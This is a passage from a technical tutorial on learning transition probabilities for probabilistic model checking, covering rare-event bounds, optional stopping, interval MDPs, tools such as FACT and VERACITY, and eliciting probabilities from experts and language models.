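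The doorway robot is a small example of such a shortcut. For the "blocked" state, all that matters is whether the blockage ends with the person moving away or the robot giving up. In the log, 96 of the 112 blockages ended the first way and 16 the second, so one estimate, 16/112 = 0.143, replaces three. If *g* is the probability that a blockage ends in failure, the robot's failure probability is *pg* / (1 − *p*(1 − *g*)), which with *p* = 0.1 gives 0.0156 as before. The shortcut can also work when the process has some hidden memory. For example, the share of blockages that end in failure can be stable even if people become more likely to move the longer they stand in the doorway.

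All these improvements together reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.75 on average when no particular requirement was considered. When Meggendorfer and colleagues also used the requirement to discard irrelevant transitions, the worst-case number fell by a factor of between 1.6 and almost 1,600. They then ran both methods on sampled data from nine benchmark models. To match the old method's precision, the new method needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples, and more than ten times fewer for six of the nine models. For Zeroconf, the protocol in which devices pick network addresses, it needed 112 samples instead of 8,880.

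Those factors compare the two methods at the precision the old one reached, which was sometimes very poor. In a model of a wireless network with a deadline, nearly 2.5 million samples left the verified probability uncertain by 0.91. The new method needed 179,000 samples to reach the same almost useless precision.

### Events that never happened

Dividing zero by *n* gives an estimate of zero, but the data support only an upper limit. If the event has probability *p* per trial, then *n* independent trials all pass without it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonable at 95% confidence is the one for which this equals 0.05, and solving the equation gives

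*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. (The rule puts the whole 5% error probability on the upper side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives an upper limit of about 3.7/*n*.) Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million failure-free trials for the same bound, because it ignores the low variance of rare events.

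One failure raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the engineer then needs 47,000 trials to establish the same bound. A system's true failure rate must be well below the bound for the system to have a good chance of passing. The chance of 30,000 trials without a failure is 74% if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, but 5% if it is 1 in 10,000.

A low limit on the failure probability per step can still allow a high probability of failure over a mission. If a robot completes 3,000 steps without failure, the rule of three bounds the failure probability at 1 in 1,000 per step. The probability of at least one failure in a 1,000-step mission may then be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

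The 3,000 observed steps make up only three missions, and three clean missions bound the mission's failure probability at 1 − 0.05^(1/3), which is also 63%. Counting steps instead of missions increases *n* but adds no evidence about missions. To bound the probability at 1%, the robot needs about 300 clean missions, or 300,000 clean steps. Breaking a mission into steps helps only when the model adds information. For example, if the model restricts failures to a few states, the engineer can test those states more often than they occur in ordinary use.

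For a property without a deadline, no number of clean trials is enough by itself. The result can jump when a tiny probability becomes zero, as it did for the crashing server, and Kueffner and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell the two cases apart from a finite log. Statistical guarantees for such properties therefore need one of two extra assumptions, either that the engineer knows which transitions are possible and only their probabilities are in doubt, or that the engineer knows a positive lower limit on every nonzero probability. If that limit is 0.001, the chance that a given possible transition does not appear in 3,000 observations of its state is at most 5%.

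Neither assumption comes from the log. Kueffner and colleagues note that a lower limit is often available for chemical reactions, while for error rates it may be easier to list the possible transitions than to say how rare they can be. If the engineer knows that a transition is possible but has never seen it, a prior or a deliberately pessimistic estimate can give it a probability above zero.

### Dependent observations and other people's logs

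Every interval so far assumes that the observations of a given state and action are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the system is a Markov chain or an MDP, this holds even though the log is one connected history, because what happens after each visit to a state does not depend on earlier visits. The assumption may fail in a real corridor. A camera that records the doorway ten times a second produces 600 rows a minute about the same person. Even separate approaches on the same day resemble each other if a conference is filling the building.

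Dependence between observations usually leaves the estimate about right but makes the interval too narrow. If the observations come in groups of *m*, and two observations in the same group have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent data. If the 1,120 approaches came from 40 days with 28 approaches each, and the correlation within a day is 0.1, this factor is 3.7. The log is then as informative about the doorway as about 300 independent approaches, and the interval should be almost twice as wide.

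The safest remedy is to count independent units, so the engineer can calculate the share of approaches blocked on each day and use the 40 daily shares as the observations. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for these shares because it applies to any independent numbers between 0 and 1, but with *n* = 40 its margin is ±0.21. To check quickly for dependence, the engineer can split the counts by what happened just before each approach, which would reveal a pattern like the lunch-hour blockages.

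Logs gathered under another policy can also mislead if that policy used information that affects the outcome but is missing from the log. Suppose a human operator watched the corridor through a camera and sent the robot to the doorway only when it looked clear. The log might show a blockage in 2% of approaches, with a narrow interval, when a robot deciding for itself would meet one in 10%. If the state included the camera view, the same counts would give correct probabilities for each view. Otherwise the engineer has to collect data under the new policy, or have the old one make some of its choices at random.

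A log collected under an old policy also has gaps. If the operator never sent the robot along the detour, the log has no data on it, and the interval for every transition there runs from 0 to 1. Kueffner and colleagues point out that bounds calculated from a fixed set of past data can still be correct with the stated confidence but may be too far apart to be useful. More data from the same source will narrow them only if the unknown policy keeps trying every action. Their guarantee holds only if the log records the full state, so it does not cover the operator with the camera. It also does not cover people who behave differently around a faster robot than around the one in the log.

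### Stopping when the result looks good

An ordinary confidence interval no longer has its stated confidence if an engineer checks it from time to time and stops collecting data when it is good enough, although this is the most natural way to collect data. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of excluding the true value when it is calculated once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If an engineer calculates an interval after each of ten equal batches, the probability that at least one of them excludes the true value is about 19%. An engineer who stops as soon as the upper limit drops below the requirement will tend to stop when the interval excludes the true value.

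Kueffner and colleagues prove that if sampling continues indefinitely and δ is small enough, then for some values of the true probability, the usual intervals, including Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson, will exclude that value at some point with probability 1. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the gap between the running average and the true value, measured in standard errors, will eventually exceed any fixed limit, though it may take an extremely long time.

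The same mistake can happen with trials without failures. A team may need 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure and restart the count whenever one occurs. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the team has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Restarting the count is legitimate after a repair that changes the failure rate, but the result then applies only to the repaired system.

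The error has been common in verification research. A typical algorithm samples the system, computes intervals, solves the resulting model and repeats until the answer is precise enough, allowing the full 5% error probability in every round. Kueffner and colleagues cite six earlier works whose correctness proofs fail for this reason. They could not find a case in which the implementations based on Hoeffding's bound failed reliably, because its intervals are wide enough to compensate for the error. Narrower intervals leave less margin, and when Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of a procedure that recomputes the Clopper-Pearson interval after every observation, it fell below the stated 90% for some true values. Of the ten simulation tools in their survey that let the user request a target precision, only two used a method with proven coverage by default, and both used Hoeffding's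 bound.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval for every sample size, and all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the engineer may check after every observation and stop for any reason. The simplest construction divides δ among the checks. If the *i*-th check receives 6δ/(π²*i*²), the shares never total more than δ, however many checks there are. The Hoeffding interval at the hundredth check is then 1.9 times as wide as it would be if that were the only check. Halving the share at each check also keeps the total within δ, but it makes the hundredth interval 4.4 times as wide, and if the checks are equally spaced, the width never approaches zero.

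Dividing the error treats each check as a separate experiment, although the checks share most of their data. A better construction uses an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets against a candidate value *q* for the unknown probability. Each observation multiplies the gambler's money by the probability the gambler had predicted for that outcome, divided by the outcome's probability under *q*. If *q* is the true value, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore discard *q* once the money exceeds 20 units. The values that remain form the 95% interval. The interval is valid for any prediction rule that uses only earlier observations, though a bad rule makes it wider.

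Suppose there are no failures, and after *i* clean steps the gambler gives a clean next step the probability (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), which is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4. Over *n* clean steps these multiply to 1/(*n* + 1), and the money won against *q* is 1 / ((*n* + 1)(1 − *q*)ⁿ). It exceeds 20 when *q* is larger than about ln(20(*n* + 1))/*n*. After 3,000 clean steps the upper limit is 0.0037, compared with 0.0010 from the rule of three. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 150,000 clean steps instead of 30,000. The limit is looser because it allows the engineer to stop at any time, though a gambler who expected failures to be rare from the start would get a tighter one. An engineer who can commit to a fixed number of trials is better off doing so and using the rule of three.

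Kueffner and colleagues compared twenty combinations of intervals and sampling methods on benchmark MDPs. They scored each by the ratio of the samples it needed to those needed by the best combination on the same model. Their preferred method scored 1.3 on average. It applies a betting test directly to the average result over each state's successors, which is the quantity the model checker needs, rather than estimating each transition probability separately. The earlier sound method, from 2019, scored 50, even after they fixed a bug in its code that reused the permitted error.

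Much of that gap comes from differences in when the checks are run and how samples are selected. Kueffner and colleagues tested the old cycle of sampling, computing intervals and solving with Clopper-Pearson intervals, giving each round a share of the permitted error that fell with the square of the round number. It scored 5.9. In their new algorithm, Clopper-Pearson with a divided error scored 1.6 or 2.1, depending on how the error was divided. An engineer without special software can therefore get most of the benefit by dividing the permitted error over a planned series of checks and using Clopper-Pearson at each one.

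## Carrying the uncertainty through to the verified result

An engineer who has an interval for every unknown transition probability still has to find how much the verified result can vary while each probability stays within its interval. The engineer also has to find how likely it is that all the intervals contain the true probabilities at once.

### Intervals through a formula

For a Markov chain with a few unknowns, the engineer can start from the formula that parametric model checking produces. FACT, a method by Calinescu and colleagues, derives this formula and uses the log to compute an interval for each unknown in it. It then searches for the lowest and highest values of the formula when every unknown stays inside its interval and the probabilities out of each state add up to 1.

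The confidence levels multiply because transitions out of different states are independent. If the intervals for two states are each correct with probability 0.975, both are correct with probability 0.95, in which case the true result lies between the lowest and highest results the intervals allow.

One requirement is that the web application must answer at least 2% of requests without using the web server or the file server, since otherwise the cache may not be worth maintaining. The formula is the product from the earlier example, here written *xy*, with *x* estimated as 187 / 3,174 and *y* as 3,174 / 5,884. The product is lowest when *x* and *y* are both at their lower limits and highest when both are at their upper limits.

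| Quantity | Estimate | Published interval | Recomputed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| static content (*y*) | 0.539 | 0.507 to 0.572 | 0.525 to 0.554 |
| answered by the cache (*x*) | 0.059 | 0.039 to 0.081 | 0.050 to 0.069 |
| product (*xy*) | 0.032 | 0.0195 to 0.0461 | 0.0264 to 0.0382 |

The published interval for the product contains 0.02, so it doesn't show whether the requirement holds. Calinescu and colleagues then let the program shift confidence from one state to the other. This narrowed the interval to [0.0208, 0.0449], and they concluded that the requirement holds.

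The last column shows the results of using the paper's printed formula on the same counts. That formula is the Wilson interval, whose half-width is roughly *z* standard errors, with *z* = 2.24 at this confidence level. The published limits result only from multiplying the standard error by *z*², which is 5.0. The same substitution reproduces the narrower published interval almost exactly, so the error seems to be in the calculation, not the method. A direct count supports the recomputed figures. The cache answered 187 of all 5,884 requests, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for that share is 0.027 to 0.037. The data in the log were therefore enough to decide the requirement without any shifting of confidence.

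Intervals that are too wide don't give false assurance, but they make the engineer collect more data than necessary. Replacing *z* by *z*² multiplies the number of observations needed by about *z*², which is five in this example.

### How much data the experiments needed

Calinescu and colleagues also simulated the web application with known probabilities to compare FACT's intervals with the true values. One requirement was that at least 65% of requests avoid both the database and the file server. The true share was about 70%. With 10,000 observations from each state whose transition probabilities were treated as unknown, FACT could establish the requirement at 94% confidence but not at 95%, where its interval ran from 64.75% to 73.96%.

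The slip probably affects these experiments too. Calinescu and colleagues report that the 99% intervals were at least twice as wide as the 85% intervals. Ordinary values of *z* would make them only about one and a half times as wide, while squared values would make them slightly more than twice as wide. With typical data, the printed formula would put the 95% interval for this requirement at about 0.69 to 0.71, less than a third as wide as the published one. Squaring *z* explains only part of that difference. The paper's observation counts may therefore be several times too high. The experiment was repeated with 100 random sets of probabilities, but the paper reports only widths and running times. Checking how often the intervals contained the true value would have revealed the problem if the rate was far above 95%.

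Their comparison between requirements is more reliable than the observation counts. For a requirement whose limit was more than 0.04 from the true value, 10,000 observations per state were enough at 99% confidence. For another, whose limit was less than 0.005 from the true value, only the largest of the four sample sizes they plotted, 100,000, was enough.

Shifting confidence between states narrowed the 95% intervals by 3% to 14% on average, depending on the requirement. This helps when the result depends much more on one unknown than on another. For the formula 0.9*x* + 0.0001*y*, the engineer can use 99.9% confidence for the interval for *y*, whose width barely affects the result, and only 95.1% for *x*. Calinescu and colleagues report in the 2016 paper on the FACT tool that it also helps when one state has many more observations than another. The search for the best split is slow, so they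 leave it off by default and recommend it when the requirement's limit falls inside the interval.

This advice weakens the guarantee. The proof assumes that the engineer divides the confidence before seeing the data, but the program tries many divisions on the same data and keeps the one with the narrowest interval. This is a milder form of collecting data until the result looks good. The engineer can avoid the problem by using an early batch of observations to choose the division and computing the interval from the rest.

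### Did the point estimate mislead?

In the wireless sensor network, the unknown was the probability that a node receives the schedule for the next round. The radio could be on for at most 5% of the time in normal running, which favours long communication periods, and for at most 40 seconds during start-up, which favours short ones. Periods from 6 to 20 seconds were acceptable under a point estimate of 0.794 for that probability, but only those from 8 to 14 seconds were under FACT's 99% interval.

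Calinescu and colleagues present this as a warning against point estimates, but they generated the data with a true probability of 0.8, so the warning can be checked. By their formulas, whole-second periods from 7 to 20 seconds meet both limits at the true value and at the point estimate of 0.794. (At 6 seconds, the radio is on about 5.4% of the time.) The point estimate therefore gave the correct range here, including 18 seconds, which the interval excluded. FACT's result is again conservative partly because of the squared *z*. With the ordinary value, the interval for the unknown probability is about 0.76 to 0.82, which supports periods from 7 to 17 seconds.

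The good result was partly luck. If the estimate is 0.805 or higher, the formulas also accept 21 seconds, which actually breaks the start-up limit slightly. Another sample of 1,000 observations would have a 36% chance of producing an estimate that high. An engineer who always chooses the longest period allowed by a point estimate will therefore choose one that is too long in more than a third of such studies, and can't tell when this has happened from the estimate alone.

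### Ranges inside the model

FACT needs a formula, which may be unmanageable for a large model or one with choices. The alternative is to put the ranges directly into the model, which makes it an interval MDP. The checker then computes the worst result that an opponent, usually called nature, could produce by picking probabilities within the ranges.

Suppose an action can lead to three states from which the robot succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The ranges for reaching them are 0.2 to 0.5, 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4. To find the worst case, start with every probability at its lower limit. These add up to 0.6, so 0.4 remains to be distributed. Nature gives as much as possible to the worst successor, which can take 0.3 before it reaches its upper limit, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the middle one. The chance of success is then

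0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.42.

Filling up the best successor first gives the best case:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Robust value iteration repeats this step for every state and action. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, write the guaranteed probability of reaching a target from state *s* as

V(s) = max over actions *a* of min over permitted μ of Σ μ(s′) · V(s′),

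where μ is a choice of transition probabilities that respects the ranges and adds up to 1, and V(s) = 1 at the target. The program starts with a rough guess for each V, applies the equation everywhere, and continues until the values stop changing. Sorting the successors by value is enough to find the worst μ. This saves a great deal of work, because the number of extreme choices can be enormous. In an example from Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, an action with 2*k* + 1 successors has (2*k* + 1) × C(2*k*, *k*) of them, where C(2*k*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items from 2*k*. For 21 successors, this is nearly 3.9 million.

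For the doorway robot, the log gave ranges of 0.08 to 0.12 for a blocked doorway, 0.52 to 0.68 for a person moving away and 0.06 to 0.16 for the robot giving up. The matching range for waiting is 0.23 to 0.38. In the worst case, the robot gives up with probability 0.16, waits with probability 0.32 and returns to the doorway with probability 0.52. The failure probability *b* from "blocked" then satisfies

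*b* = 0.16 + 0.32*b* + 0.52 × 0.12*b*,

so *b* = 0.259, and the failure probability per delivery is 0.12 × 0.259 = 0.031. The best case is 0.007. The limit of 0.02 lies between them, so the log does not settle the requirement. These four ranges are each 95% intervals, so the guaranteed confidence that all of them are correct is only 80%. Raising it to 95% widens the result to about 0.006 to 0.036.

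Robust value iteration can also find a good policy when the ranges are too wide to verify the existing one. Under the point estimates, the doorway has a lower failure probability (0.0156) than the detour (0.018). A robust policy takes the detour because the doorway's worst case is higher than 0.018. If the detour's figure is accurate, this policy meets the requirement without further data. If the doorway estimates are also accurate, taking the detour causes about two or three more failures per thousand deliveries than the doorway would.

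The model's range is wider than necessary for the existing policy. The log contains 16 failures in 1,024 deliveries, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.009 to 0.025 for the failure rate. This is about half as wide as the model's range at the same confidence, because the model allows every estimate to be wrong in the unfavourable direction at once. A direct count is better when the log already contains the outcomes in question. But it can't predict the effect of a new policy or a replaced component, which is usually why people build a model.

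### Fixed and changing probabilities

A range of 0.4 to 0.6 can describe a fixed but unknown probability, or one that may change at every step within the range. Interval MDPs normally use the second meaning. Calinescu and colleagues cite a proof that for Markov chains with ranges, both meanings give the same bounds on the probability of ever reaching a state. The value that is worst at the first visit to a state is also worst at later visits, because the situation is the same.

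The two meanings give different results when a property requires different outcomes on different visits. Suppose the robot passes a doorway on the way out and again on the way back, and the property is that the doorway is clear the first time and blocked the second. Let *q* be the probability that it is clear, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If *q* is fixed, the property has probability *q*(1 − *q*), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25. If *q* can differ between the two visits, the result can be as low as 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 or as high as 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The second range is twenty times as wide, though the data are the same.

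The wider limits are safe under both meanings, because nature's choices include keeping *q* constant. They also hold for a doorway that gets busier during the day, but only while *q* stays inside the interval. An interval computed from a log describes the average *q* over the logged period, and *q* at lunch hour may lie well outside it.

Different states can also depend on the same unknown probability. A vehicle may be equally likely to slip on every patch of sand, or a hundred messages may pass over one unreliable radio link. An ordinary interval MDP gives each state its own range, and the checker uses the worst value in each state separately. If a higher slipping probability is bad everywhere, this doesn't change the result, because the worst value is the upper limit in every state. If a higher probability is bad in some states and good in others, the worst case combines high values in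 some states with low values in others, even though the sand is equally slippery in all of them.

### Learning shared unknowns

Treating states as independent also wastes data. If fifty states share one slipping probability, the engineer can pool their observations and compute a single interval. This technique, called parameter tying, works only when the probabilities are identical. Schnitzer and colleagues extend it to probabilities that depend on the same unknowns through different formulas.

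Their example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a command arrives is *v*₁θ₁ + *v*₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are known weights for that position. Each interval the engineer computes from the log restricts the possible pairs (θ₁, θ₂).

Suppose the rover has often visited a position that uses only the first channel, and the interval for the probability there, θ₁, is 0.78 to 0.82. At a second position, which uses both channels equally, the interval is 0.68 to 0.72. The rover has never visited a third position, which uses only the second channel, so its interval in an ordinary interval MDP is 0 to 1. But the probability at the second position is the average of θ₁ and θ₂, so θ₂, the probability at the third position, is twice the probability at the second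 minus θ₁. It therefore lies between 2 × 0.68 − 0.82 = 0.54 and 2 × 0.72 − 0.78 = 0.66.

Finding the best policy when nature must use the same θ₁ and θ₂ everywhere is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all such models. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of possibilities slightly, which keeps the guarantee but loosens the bounds. Their most practical version computes the lowest and highest value of each formula over all pairs (θ₁, θ₂) that fit the data, as in the calculation above, and puts these ranges into an ordinary interval MDP. A tighter version lets nature choose a pair separately for each state and action, but the program must solve an optimisation problem for every state and action in every round. A version that needs less computation first computes a separate range for each unknown, which discards the relation between them.

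The experiments covered six kinds of model in three sizes each, with 100,000 simulated runs per model and 99.9% confidence. The baseline already pooled identical probabilities. The table gives the limits for the best policy in the true model, and its right-hand column uses the practical version.

| Model | Quantity | Pooling only | Shared unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft, smallest | probability | 0.67 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
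| Mars rover, smallest | probability | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| engagement, medium | expected total | 38.6 to 46.8 | 40.8 to 45.3 |
| betting game, largest | expected total | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| glider, largest | expected total | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76 |

The improvement ranges from slightly less than a factor of two, for the engagement model, to a precise bound for the rover, where the baseline could not exclude complete failure. The practical method took 115 seconds on the rover model, compared with 92 for the baseline. It ran out of time on one instance with 185,209 different formulas, where the faster version still gave a range of 25.4 to 31.7 instead of 13 to 110. However, the faster version is less dependable. On the smallest engagement model, it gave an upper limit of 5,422, compared with 49.3 from pooling alone.

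All these gains depend on the formulas being right. Schnitzer and colleagues generated their data from models that obey the assumed formulas exactly, so their experiments don't measure the harm from a wrong formula. If a crater wall blocks the second channel at the rover's unvisited position, the range 0.54 to 0.66 excludes the true value, which the range 0 to 1 included.

The method includes a partial check of the formulas. If the formulas are right, the chance that no values of the unknowns fit all the intervals is at most 0.1% at this confidence level. If none fit, the engineer has strong evidence against the formulas and can fall back on the separate intervals. The check can only find conflicts among places the rover has visited, and it would miss the crater wall.

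### Ranges that include zero

If a transition's range includes zero, the bounds on the result also cover models without that transition. In the version of the doorway model with very short time steps, the person moves away with probability 0.002 per step and the robot gives up with probability 0.001. With ranges of 0.001 to 0.003 for moving away and 0.0005 to 0.0015 for giving up, the robot's failure probability per delivery lies between 0.016 and 0.063. If both lower limits are zero instead, it can be anywhere from 0 (the robot never gives up) to 0.1 (the person never moves away, so every blockage ends in failure).

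Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower limit above zero, and unstable otherwise. Robust value iteration can handle both kinds when the property is about reaching a target. The difference matters more for properties about behaviour that never ends, such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again". To check these, the program combines the model with an automaton, a machine that tracks progress towards the property. In a stable model, nature can change the probabilities but not the graph of possible transitions, so the first stage of the analysis can ignore the probabilities, as it does for an ordinary MDP. In an unstable model, nature can also change the graph, so the problem becomes a game between the controller and nature. Solving it requires a more restrictive type of automaton, which can be much larger.

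Even with a stable model, the calculation may not converge. Bahmani and colleagues compute a lower and an upper estimate for each state and repeat the calculation until the two meet, but in one of their examples the lower estimate settles at 0.1 while the upper one stays at 1. The upper estimate of a state in a loop depends partly on itself, so a value that is too high can persist indefinitely. Bahmani and colleagues therefore multiply the upper estimates by a factor slightly below 1 in every round. The final answer is never higher than the true guaranteed probability, and a factor closer to 1 brings it closer to that probability. With this method and a second, exact one, they analysed models of a drone with up to 14.9 million transitions.

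They also argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every transition in the log has a positive estimated probability. Whether this is true depends on how the engineer computes the ranges. Clopper-Pearson gives a lower limit above zero once an event has occurred, but Hoeffding's inequality may not. Its interval for the robot giving up started at 0 even after 16 such events. Transitions absent from the log are a larger problem, because the data are consistent with each having a probability of up to about 3/*n*. The model is therefore stable only if the engineer rules them out on other grounds.

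If engineers know that a transition is possible, they commonly replace its lower limit of zero with a tiny positive number. This preserves the graph, as Schnitzer and colleagues note, but it hardly narrows the result. With lower limits of one in a billion in the doorway model, the failure probability still ranges from almost 0 to almost 0.1. Narrowing that range requires a realistic lower limit or a deadline in the property.

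### When the range straddles the requirement

If the limit in the requirement lies inside the computed range, the data don't show whether the requirement is satisfied or violated. The engineer usually responds by collecting more data, and has to decide which data to collect. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) automates this decision for software whose components can be tested separately. Its tool, VERACITY, uses FACT to compute intervals for all the requirements and stops if they show whether the requirements are satisfied. Otherwise it divides a fixed testing budget among the components, runs the tests, adds the results to the data and starts again.

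To divide the budget, the tool takes the derivative of each undecided result with respect to each component's probabilities. It gives more weight to a requirement if the interval is wide and the limit lies near its middle, because that requirement probably needs the most data. Each component's share of the budget is proportional to the weighted total of its derivatives, and expensive tests use up that share faster. If one requirement looks close to being violated, the tool concentrates on it, because a single violation is enough to reject the system.

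No rule can always choose the tests that take the least effort. Alasmari and colleagues give the example of two web services that must both be available with a probability of at least 0.9. If one of them never works, testing only that one takes the least effort, but nobody knows beforehand which it is. They aim instead to do better on average than an equal division of effort would.

In the main VERACITY example, a system monitors patients at home and calls on three outside services, for medical analysis, pharmacy deliveries and alarms. One requirement is that the probability of any alarm failing during the system's lifetime stays below 0.26. Starting without data, VERACITY settled all three requirements at a testing cost of 55,000 units, compared with 125,000 when it split the budget equally. These figures come from one simulated run. The absolute costs may be too high because they depend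 on FACT's intervals, but both strategies used the same intervals.

VERACITY allows the full 5% error in every round. This example took 11 rounds, or 25 with equal spending. Because the budget fixes the maximum number of rounds in advance, an engineer can instead divide the 5% among them.

The rule also takes no account of how much data each component already has. The wider theory of experiment design, which concerns the choice of observations before making them, does. If *d* is the derivative of the result with respect to a probability *p*, and the log contains *n* observations of it, this probability contributes about

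*d*² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

to the variance of the result. One more observation lowers the contribution by about 1/*n* of its value.

For the doorway robot, one unknown is whether the doorway is blocked, with *d* = 0.171, *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,120. The other is whether a blockage ends in failure, with *d* = 0.108, *p* = 0.143 and *n* = 112. They contribute 0.0000023 and 0.0000127 to the variance, so one more observed blockage reduces it about 50 times as much as one more observed approach. VERACITY's rule uses only the derivatives and would spend about 60% of the budget on approaches at equal cost per test. The difference is much smaller when all components start without data, as in the home-monitoring example.

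If the estimates stay the same, showing that the robot's failure probability is below 0.02 will take about 2,900 more ordinary deliveries or about 800 more blockages. Staging the blockages with a colleague in the doorway could save weeks, if the colleague behaves like a visitor.

Collecting enough data is not always practical, because the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true failure probability and the limit. If the true probability were 0.019, the robot would need about 75,000 deliveries, and if it were exactly 0.02, no amount of data would show whether the robot meets the requirement. Calinescu and colleagues point out that the designer can also change the system and repeat the analysis. For example, if the robot gave up half as often at each step and waited instead, its estimated failure probability would fall to about 0.0085, and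 fewer than 600 deliveries would normally be enough to confirm that it meets the requirement.

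## Obtaining probabilities from experts, physics and simulation

A new robot has no log, and a fault that occurs once in a million hours is too rare to appear in any log its designers have time to collect. Existing data may also come from another building or an earlier version of the software. In these cases, the engineer has to take the transition probability from people who know the process, from physical laws or from another model. Unlike event counts, these sources don't come with a way to calculate their likely error, so much of the work is finding out how wrong they tend to be.

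### Asking experts

Suppose the doorway robot is about to move to a hospital where nobody has recorded how often people block the doorways. The engineer starts by defining the event, because a porter who is asked how often the doorway is blocked may estimate the share of the day, while the probability in the model is the share of the robot's approaches. A better question is how many times, out of 1,000 approaches during visiting hours, the robot will find a person standing within a metre of the door.

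The question must also specify the starting state and the action, because experts who imagine different conditions will give different answers even if they agree about the world. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, encountered this problem when comparing estimates from language models with those of human experts on a ransomware attack. The two sets of estimates differed systematically on one quantity. The written reasons showed an ambiguity about what the estimate should take as given, and a rerun with clearer instructions produced consistent estimates.

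Next, the engineer asks for quantiles instead of a single number. The porter might say there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 40 in 1,000, an even chance that it is below 100, and a 5% chance that it is above 250. Asking for the outer values first encourages him to think about unusual days before he settles on a best guess.

The engineer also asks the expert test questions to which only the engineer knows the answers. These questions should resemble the real one as closely as possible, for example by asking about blocked doorways in hospitals that do have logs. If the porter's 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time, his range for the new hospital is probably too narrow as well.

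### Performance weights or agreement

Several experts will give several ranges, and the engineer needs a rule for combining them. In Roger Cooke's classical model, each expert's weight depends on the test questions. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should on average have 0.5 true answers below the 5% value, 4.5 between that and the median, 4.5 between the median and the 95% value, and 0.5 above. If *s* is the observed share in each of the four intervals and *e* the expected share, the mismatch over *N* questions is

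2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*e*).

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. An expert with counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0 scores 0.55. A second expert with counts of 3, 2, 3 and 2, whose ranges missed half the answers, scores 0.014. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if the second expert's information score is twice the first's, the second expert gets only about 5% of the combined weight. The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

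Ten questions are not many, and about one well-calibrated expert in ten will score below 0.1 by chance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, used 33 professional studies to test whether performance weights still help on new questions. Most of the individual experts in these studies failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level. When Colson and Cooke used the same questions to set the weights and score the result, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest, performance weights still won in 26 studies on calibration and information together. Performance weights did worse than equal weights on calibration alone, but won overall because their ranges were much more informative. An engineer who mainly wants the range to contain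 the true value therefore has a reason to prefer equal weights.

Other protocols rely more on discussion. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) lists the steps of SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, as training, individual judgements, group discussion and consensus, after which the facilitator fits a distribution to the agreed judgements. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), the experts also compare their reasons, but they then revise their estimates in private and the facilitator averages them, so they don't have to agree. The older Delphi method keeps the experts apart. They send in estimates with reasons, receive an anonymous summary and revise their estimates over several rounds.

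Discussion can correct a misunderstood question or bring out a fact that only one person knew. A confident speaker can also lead the others towards a mistake. Test questions partly protect against this. If the experts still disagree, the engineer can run the model checker once with each expert's estimate. If the requirement holds under every estimate, the engineer doesn't need to combine them.

All these procedures take a lot of time and work. Lorenz and Fritz cite three to four months for a three-round Delphi study. For a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. It therefore makes sense to ask experts only about the probabilities at the top of the engineer's ranking.

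### Language models in place of experts

A language model can answer the same questions in minutes. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models gave a best estimate and a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones (43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and under 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5), but more reasoning did not consistently improve the results. Newer models may do better.

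The models also tended to give estimates that were too low. On one set of American health questions, their median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. If they also underestimate how often a component fails or a person gets in the way, a system will look safer than it is.

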